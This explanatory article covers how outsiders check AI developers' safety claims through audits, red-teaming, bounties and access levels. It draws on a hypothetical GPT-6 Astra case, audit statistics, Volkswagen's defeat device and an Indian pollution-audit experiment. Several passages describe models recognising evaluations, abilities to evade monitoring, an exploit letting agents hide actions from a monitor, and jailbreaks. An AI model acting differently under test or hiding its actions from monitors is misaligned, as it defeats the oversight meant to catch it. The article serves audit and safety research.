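# Checking AI developers' claims from outside: third-party audits, red-team exchanges and bug bounties

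## What AI developers claim and how outsiders can check it

AI developers make public claims about their models, for example that a model is safe to release, treats people fairly or keeps private data private. The companies hold most of the evidence for these claims. Outsiders can get some of that evidence, or at least an independent judgement of it, through third-party audits, outside testing, tests that developers run on each other's models, and cash rewards for reported flaws, known as bug bounties. Auditing came to AI from finance and air travel, and bug bounties came from computer security. In AI, these checks are new and mostly voluntary, and evaluators are unsure how much they can prove with them.

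### A claim about biological attacks

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model. Companies usually release a new model with a "system card", a report on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a grade for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It adds that OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards meant to prevent such help "sufficient" for public launch.

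For some of this, a reader can check whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other. OpenAI gave Astra's answers to the most severe class of biological requests a safety score of 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, put its own requests to a safeguarded version of Astra, which refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. Four private firms, which OpenAI's account does not name, looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and found none that met the criteria for a serious one.

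The scores of 0.998 and 82.9% may not measure the same thing. SecureBio's standard may differ from OpenAI's policy, and when SecureBio assessed Sol, it noted that answers other than refusals vary a good deal in risk. OpenAI's card includes neither set of requests, so a reader cannot tell whether the remaining sixth of SecureBio's requests drew textbook biology or something an attacker could use.

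Most outsiders cannot check some claims at all. The public text on safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI withholds partly because it contains information useful to attackers. OpenAI tested the safeguards against three detailed attack scenarios and showed those only to selected outsiders. It is less concerned about a single harmful answer getting through, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A virologist outside that group might well dispute this hypothesis, but would have to do so without seeing the scenarios. A percentage also doesn't show how thoroughly the tester was able to look. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often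 needs 20 business days or more.

### Four kinds of claim

The biological claim is about safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page list of the main points about Astra, includes it alongside other kinds of claims, which need different evidence.

Some claims are about what a model can do. OpenAI writes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A few demonstrations would be strong evidence for that. It is much harder to show that a model *cannot* do something. Anthropic makes a claim of this kind when it treats Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. A model may fail a test only because the tester did not try hard enough, which is why OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower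 bound. Results also depend on how a test is scored. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all those responses as correct, the score for the same run was 90%, above the baseline.

Claims about behaviour concern what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. It cites a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a model may act differently when it recognises a test. On a shared set of these simulated tasks, OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected an evaluation in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% for the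 original work sessions, which several models had produced. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, distinguished capability from behaviour. It found that Astra has abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but declined to say whether it does so.

A claim about safeguards covers the refusals trained into the model, the software that scans conversations and the bans on suspicious accounts together, so testing the model alone can mislead. In one set of jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, Astra refused 98.2% of severe biological attacks and Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI had generated the attacks with software instructed to break its past models, so Sol's low score was expected and the gap overstates the progress.

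The last group of claims concerns what the company does internally. OpenAI reports that it encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors all internal work that the model does with tools, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Outsiders can't confirm these claims by prompting the model; they need logs, code and conversations with staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, had such access at OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Their review covered the system up to July 21, before OpenAI had finished expanding it, so the finding does not contradict the September claims. OpenAI told them that it had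 patched the production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives an early and systematic list of remedies. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote the report with a large group of colleagues after a workshop in April 2019. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles. Brundage and his colleagues thought this a weak basis for trust, because principles bind nobody and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps them. People who board an aeroplane, they observed, rely on the laws, norms and institutions behind its safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. They argued that AI needed verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely, a looser standard than mathematical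 proof.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) proposed ten mechanisms, six of them technical. Audit trails would log the steps in a system's design and operation, since AI systems lacked such records. Interpretability research would make it easier to scrutinise how a model works, and privacy-preserving machine learning would make developers' privacy promises more robust. The hardware proposals were chips with better security features, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics, who cannot test industry's claims without it.

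The four institutional mechanisms deal with people and their incentives, and each answers a particular problem.

Third-party auditing is a way to check developers' claims when the evidence is secret. Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems open to misuse, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged, secured access could examine the private material and report whether the company's claims are accurate. The 2020 paper recommended a task force to study who should conduct audits and who should pay for them. The options for conducting them included a body with government-backed power to punish, a group of government agencies, private experts, or the company's own auditors with published results.

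Red team exercises are meant to find risks that a developer has not thought of. People who did not build a system may find it easier to adopt an attacker's mindset. Researchers who proposed that companies also pool their methods warned that if every red team learns the same techniques, all of them may miss the same flaw and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

Bounties offer unaffiliated people a reward and a formal channel for reporting flaws. Before bounties, outsiders who found bias in an AI system mostly went to the press or social media. A company that offers bounties has to decide how much to pay for flaws of each severity, who judges the submissions and when to disclose them. It might sometimes make sense to pay for reports of a flaw that nobody can yet fix, since users would still benefit from knowing about it.

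Companies tend to report good news rather than share incidents, because a company that publishes its failures harms its own reputation while everyone else benefits from the lessons. A neutral party could ease this problem by collecting cases under a non-disclosure agreement and sharing them without names.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that even with its proposed mechanisms in place, governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Progress on audits has been slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. When companies grant more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can heavily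 influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### The tools and the parties

Writers on the subject use these terms loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that someone can fix the weakness. In a red-team exchange, developers test each other's models and share what they find. A bounty is a published offer of money for reports of a defined kind of flaw. Bug bounties cover security or safety flaws, and bias bounties cover unfair treatment of groups. An audit is a structured check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion and may draw on all the other tools. Even a good evaluation is not an audit on its own, because it doesn't show whether the company described its safeguards truthfully or followed its own rules.

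The other distinction is who does the checking. The first party is the developer. A second party deals directly with the product, typically as a customer deciding whether to buy it. A third party neither built the system nor is buying it, and reaches its own conclusions. A rival developer in a red-team exchange counts as a third party, although it competes with the company whose model it tests. A third party's findings can also reach the public through the developer, as when OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings in the Astra card.

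Six bodies recur in the field:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator. It takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and subsidised computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, NPR reports.
- Apollo Research looks for models that could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It is one of four evaluators, with METR and Transluce, that signed agreements in November 2026 to work with access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
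- Transluce is a research nonprofit. Its part at OpenAI is to look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a US nonprofit think tank that Brundage co-founded and launched in January 2026. Its aim, as Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, puts it, is to make third-party auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal".
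- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, often before release.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

### Kinds of access

What any of these bodies can find out depends on the access the company gives it. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents this as the minimum an audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor choose new questions. The paper adds that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That was reasonable to write in 2024, but it holds only as long as a model behaves the same way under test as in use,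 and the Astra figures on suspected evaluations give some reason to doubt this.

White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) explains that an auditor with this access can mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see what it does once its refusals are gone. Intermediate levels of access are often called grey-box. The four firms that attacked Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. SecureBio received a "helpful-only" version of the model, which let it measure the biological knowledge behind the refusals without access to the weights.

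Auditors can also be given documents and interviews. What Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access covers training methods, source code, data, deployment details and findings from internal tests. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Only this kind of access bears directly on claims about internal practice. Companies have a fair reason to be careful about granting it, because the more an auditor sees, the closer that auditor generally comes to being able to rebuild the system. A company with something to hide can also use this risk as an excuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must disclose their access and methods, since readers cannot interpret the results otherwise.

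### The biological claim under each tool

A claim about safeguards must be precise before anyone can check it. A single harmful answer would disprove the claim that the safeguards stop the model from helping with a biological attack, and OpenAI does not claim that much. It concedes that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, probably exist for any model of this type, and describes its refusals, blocks and bans as creating "meaningful friction". A testable version might be that a person without laboratory training, working for a month through ordinary accounts, cannot get usable help with more than a stated share of the steps towards a known pathogen.

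An evaluation would yield a rate, such as SecureBio's 82.9%. SecureBio also tested Sol (66.2%), so its results show the direction of change. They would be more useful with a breakdown of how dangerous the unrefused answers were. A fixed set of requests cannot represent an attacker who rephrases, splits up the task and comes back the next day.

Red-teaming is aimed at that attacker. If it succeeds, the evidence is about as strong as evidence can be, since anyone with the same access can repeat the attack. If it fails, the value of the result depends on the effort behind it and on what would have counted as success. For the four firms, a jailbreak first had to make the model do more of what OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the jailbreak had reduced the model's ability to do the work. Under that rule, the firms could find no jailbreaks even if smaller leaks existed.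 OpenAI gives a partial measure of effort for its own automated attacks, about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard high-end chip for one portion of the work. Hours and headcounts for the outside firms would also help.

In an exchange, another developer would test OpenAI's models with biological questions and attack software that it had built for its own models and that OpenAI's safety training had not covered. If it ran the same tests on both sets of models, the public could compare the two companies' safeguards on the same scale, which is rarely possible.

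A bounty would bring in reports from people whom nobody thought to hire. It would also give a rough measure of how hard the safeguards are to break. If a large reward for a universal biological jailbreak goes unclaimed for months, breaking them is probably hard, provided that capable people tried, and only the company knows how many did. In its 2025 report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic cites a bug bounty both as one of the protections and as a source of red-teaming evidence about the others. Incident reports would add evidence from real use, such as which accounts were banned for seeking help with a pathogen and how far their users got before the ban.

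An auditor could review all of this and then ask for the internal Safeguards Report. The auditor would compare it with the public summary, check that SecureBio tested the configuration customers use, and find out whether OpenAI set its pass marks before or after it saw the results. The auditor could also interview the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that made a recommendation on the safeguards, and ask what result would have led them to advise against the launch. The more the auditor had to take on the company's word, the less confidence the conclusion would deserve, and proposed "assurance levels" for audits are meant to grade this.

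## Theory: what a clean test result can prove

Outside testers often report finding no problem. For example, four firms attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no serious jailbreak. Such a result may mean that the system is safe or that the testers missed something. How confidently a reader can rule out a missed problem depends on how the testers searched and what the company let them see.

### Random trials and the 3/n bound

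A test with no failures can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from those the system receives in ordinary use, runs each one separately and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

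In medicine this is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who may think a technique is safe because none of their own patients has been harmed yet.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Unlike a surgeon, an AI model may well handle ten million requests a day, and at that rate it could fail 10,000 times daily. The true rate may be much lower, but a system that fails once in 4,300 uses has an even chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and would then fail about 2,300 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean trials. Whether that matters depends on the type of failure, since a company can tolerate 2,300 clumsy answers a day far more easily than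 2,300 usable instructions for a weapon.

The bound is also a poor guide to what will probably happen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use the upper limit to be conservative may make worse decisions when later calculations depend on it. They prefer to start from what is already known about the failure rate and update it with the test. Testers who assume they know nothing still have to choose a starting point, because there are several standard ways to express ignorance and they give different results. After 3,000 clean trials, one gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 and another about 1 in 1,600.

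Besides a large n, the rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, points out. Test sets for AI models can easily break the independence condition. If a tester writes 30 questions and has software reword each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may carry little more information than 30 would. In that case, the upper bound on the failure rate would be close to 3/30, or 10%, rather than 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

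Attackers break the second condition. Someone who wants a harmful answer tries different requests, keeps the ones that nearly work and shares the ones that do, rather than drawing requests at random. A jailbreak that one ordinary user in ten million would stumble on may succeed nearly every time for a person who knows it. Or suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. The 3/n bound would still be correct for ordinary users, but it wouldn't limit how often someone who knew the string could make the model misbehave.

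Red-teamers search where they expect to find failures, so an hour of skilled attack can reveal more about misuse than thousands of random prompts. But nobody knows what share of possible attacks they have covered, so a search that finds nothing has no equivalent of the 3/n bound. Readers have to judge how likely those red-teamers, with their time and tools, were to find a flaw if there was one.

### How much to believe a clean report

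Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what follows from that judgement. Suppose 30 of 100 AI models have a serious flaw, and an auditor finds and reports 80% of serious flaws and never reports one that isn't there. The auditor will report flaws in 24 models and miss 6. The 70 sound models also get clean reports, so 6 of the 76 models with clean reports are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 8%.

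Now suppose the auditor suppresses half of its findings under pressure, such as the fear of losing the client who pays for the audit. Only 12 of the flawed models get a bad report. The other 18 get clean reports, as do the 70 sound models, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 18 in 88, or about 20%. A clean report may have the same wording with or without this pressure, so a reader who doesn't know about the pressure will put the risk at 8%.

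These inputs are invented, and other inputs give other answers:

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | Share of flaws the auditor reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 80% | 23% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% |

A weak audit hardly changes what a reader should believe, even if the auditor is honest. False alarms matter less here. If the auditor in the first row also wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, the final figure would rise only from 8% to 9%.

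A second clean report from an equally good auditor would lower the 8% to below 2% if the two auditors make their mistakes independently. If both use the same methods and miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 8%.

### What each kind of access adds

The share of flaws that an auditor can find depends heavily on access, and Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access leaves it too low. They write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/n bound assumes random sampling, but an attacker will not choose inputs at random.

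A black-box auditor can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand and let software search for attacks by trial and error. But the auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If a harmful request fails, the model may have refused it or a filter around the model may have blocked it, and the auditor can't tell what would happen if the filter broke. A developer who learns the questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model why it gave an answer doesn't help much either, since its stated reasons often don't match the process that produced the answer.

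Grey-box access might add the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor could then see a forbidden answer becoming more likely before it appears, and attack software can follow that signal.

With white-box access, an auditor can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change with each small change to the input. Attacks on image models are far more effective with gradients than with blind search. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change by a small amount, so researchers have had to find approximations. An auditor can also skip the text and alter the model's internal activity directly. Some failures are easier to provoke this way, so if the model stays safe, that is better evidence about its worst case.

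White-box access also lets an auditor look for evidence that a failure is absent, which queries cannot do well. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but can only collect examples. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

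In several experiments before 2024, fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety measures. An auditor who does the same can see what a thief with a copy of the weights, or a customer whom the company allows to fine-tune the model, could get out of it.

Information from outside the model helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested doesn't need to test it again. An auditor who knows that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group can look for that group's biases. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents can also show why a company chose one design over another and what it did when its own tests went badly.

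The evidence for these advantages is uneven. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people were among the most effective. They also describe interpretability tools as imperfect, and in 2024 nobody had scaled a thorough analysis of a model's workings much beyond simple tasks. But their general point doesn't depend on how well any one tool works, because a white-box auditor can do everything a black-box auditor can.

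*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives reasons to value black-box tests anyway. They don't depend on how a system works inside, and they avoid some risks of deeper access. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more than this minimum, but the case for deeper access is strongest when a company claims that its model never does something.

Companies object that deeper access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can do white-box work while the weights stay on the company's servers. A remote interface could let the auditor run tools on the model without copying it, or the auditor could develop tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. For the most sensitive work, auditors could work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditors,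 who also see secrets, work under confidentiality clauses and legal rules on conflicts of interest. A company's own researchers may be a bigger risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

These replies show that the risk is manageable in principle, but much of what they require didn't exist in 2024. Some outputs that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about what the interface may return. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could cite a trial with Anthropic and AISI in secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that protect both the model and the test questions, but it used only small systems that were not in production. The three weeks that METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that a company can arrange deep access when it wants to. It may not want to, because a thorough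 audit can expose weak performance or careless risk management and bring legal liability.

### Passing with a different system

Deeper access helps only if the auditor tests the same system that the public gets. In the best-known case where this wasn't true, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that cheated on emissions tests.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how the software worked. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and followed published driving cycles. The software detected those cycles and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 engineers added a feature that used the steering wheel's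 angle to recognise tests more reliably. They installed it in existing cars through an update, which the company presented to regulators and customers as an improvement to durability and emissions.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fraud, because every repetition would have triggered the same software. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road instead and published the discrepancy in March 2014. Volkswagen staff then spent more than 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015, and announced a week later that it would screen for defeat devices in its regular checks, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

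An AI company could do something similar by routing an auditor's queries to a better-behaved model. (A model may also behave differently under test without its developer planning it.) *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source of data cannot detect this kind of manipulation. In the paper's setup, a platform opens a special interface for auditors, as the law requires. The auditor uses it to check a fairness rule, for example that a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is at least 80% of the other group's.

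In the proof, the platform knows the rule and sees the auditor's queries. If its real system breaks the rule, the platform looks for a set of answers that would satisfy the rule. If no such set exists, every platform would fail the audit, so the audit is useless. Otherwise, the platform returns those answers. A fair and honest platform could have returned the same ones, and the auditor sees nothing else, so further queries don't help. Passing the audit therefore shows only that the answers satisfy the rule, and the real system may be as biased as before.

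The auditor needs a second source that the platform doesn't control, such as the results that ordinary users see. In a revised version of the paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The two sources needn't match perfectly if the auditor knows how often they would disagree on an honest platform.

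In a test on census data, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 of 750 queries used as cross-checks, the method detected manipulation in 70% of cases. On an honest platform, wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks. If the platform had altered a tenth of the checked answers, there would be about 19. The auditor must get the error rate for the guesses from a source other than the platform, which could overstate it so that altered answers pass as wrong guesses.

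A company can also pass honestly and change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much less fair the system can become if it has to keep the same answers only on the cases the auditor checked. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The company can widen this gap by accepting people it had refused in the favoured group and refusing people it had accepted in the other. Let N be the number of people whose answers could be changed in this way, B the number of cases the auditor can check and s the size of the larger group. If N is larger than B, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, however well the auditor chooses the cases.

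Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 in each of two groups, and a system accepts 40% of each group. The company could reverse 300 refusals in one group and 200 acceptances in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 100 people, the company can pass with a gap of zero and then deploy a system with a gap of (500 − 100)/500, or 80 percentage points. Even this much protection requires the auditor to check only people among those 500. A random sample would protect less because it would include others, and a sample that also had to give an accurate estimate of the gap would usually protect less too.

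These are worst-case figures, which assume a company can build a model that gives any pattern of answers the company wants. When Verma and colleagues tried the manipulation with ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the gaps stayed below the theoretical limit. Larger audits reduced the gaps further but didn't remove them. The mathematics also covers only yes-or-no decisions about a fixed list of people, so it gives no figure for a chatbot, although a chatbot's possible inputs outnumber any auditor's sample by far more than ten to one.

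A company that supplies the test data may be able to get a clean result without changing its system. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) analyses how a company could pick records on which a biased system looks fair while keeping the sample statistically indistinguishable from the full data.

One defence is for the auditor to know something that the company doesn't, unlike in the Volkswagen case, where engineers could look up the driving cycle. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises how an auditor can use prior knowledge to catch manipulated answers. According to Verma and colleagues, earlier research found that such knowledge can limit manipulation under certain conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but leaves the audit vulnerable once it's public.

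### AI Assurance Levels

An audit report should therefore state which mistakes and kinds of deception the auditor could have caught. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
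|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; output probabilities; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Possible now; early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; full safety documents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company followed its stated rules in the areas examined, and its own test results hold up | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
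| 3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; checks on the hardware itself; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown break in well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying hard to cheat | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

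Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Some other industries would not call this an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe the access as black-box, although the output probabilities would make it grey-box in Casper's terms.

At Level 2 the auditor works for months and repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether the company ran them as described. The auditor also compares how the audited model and the publicly used model behave statistically, to check whether the company is showing one system and selling another. But the auditor still assumes good faith overall, so a company willing to falsify documents or hide a whole project could pass the audit.

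Level 3 is meant to catch most of that. Auditors stay for years, and a body other than the company pays them. They account for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained hardware use.

Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it. Auditors would destructively test samples of hardware for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for revealing computing power the company had not reported.

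Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (systems within about a year of the best available) and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough estimates are that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million a year. The dates they gave were guesses that depended on investment, and the Level 2 date has passed. The review at OpenAI examined some areas in depth, but it lasted three weeks and Level 2 requires months.

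The levels describe what an auditor saw and did, but not how often such an auditor would catch a serious flaw. We can reasonably expect the detection rate to rise from one level to the next, but a reader doing the Bayesian calculation still has to guess whether Level 2 means a rate of 40% or 80%.

### Auditing the company, and letting findings expire

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and give it as their reason for auditing whole organisations. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. An auditor who finds the best-known product well controlled may miss a riskier internal model.

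Components that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation, yet assist with the same project once someone builds it into an agent, a program that uses tools over many steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Security can also vary between parts of a system. A company may protect its public interface well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who takes the weights gets the model without the public product's refusals and filters.

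So an auditor has to examine the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as the models. Interviews may show that staff routinely cut corners, or that the person who signed a safety document was under pressure to finish it by a launch date. Such facts help the auditor decide how far to trust the company's other evidence. But an organisation is far harder to test than a model, and much of what the auditor concludes about its culture will be a matter of judgement.

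Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Even if the model stays the same, the company may give it a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these can change the risk. The 3/n bound may also no longer hold if the company alters the system a week after 3,000 clean trials. Under their proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and an auditor would flag or downgrade it after a material change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new training run or release would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour.

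Aviation has a similar rule: an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products much more often, and there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. Auditors who set the threshold too low will be re-examining trivial updates every week, but if they set it too high, a company could make many small changes, keep its certificate, and end up selling a system that no auditor has examined.

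## Evidence from other industries on who pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Auditors who report problems risk losing clients, and a reputation for leniency can win new ones. These incentives can bias reports even if nobody offers a bribe. The regulators, investors or customers who rely on a report are harmed if it is wrong, but they have no say in who writes it.

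Measuring how much this conflict of interest matters is hard, because a researcher has to know what the auditor should have found. This is easier with pollution, since a second team can remeasure the same chimney or drain. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that did this at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

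### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

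Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a fee had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. By lottery, 233 of them came under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The reform changed four things:

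- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
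- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

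### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot) from their boilers, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. If plants had really been aiming just below the limit, the re-checks would have clustered in that range too, but only 19% of them fell there.

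The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Overstatement of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

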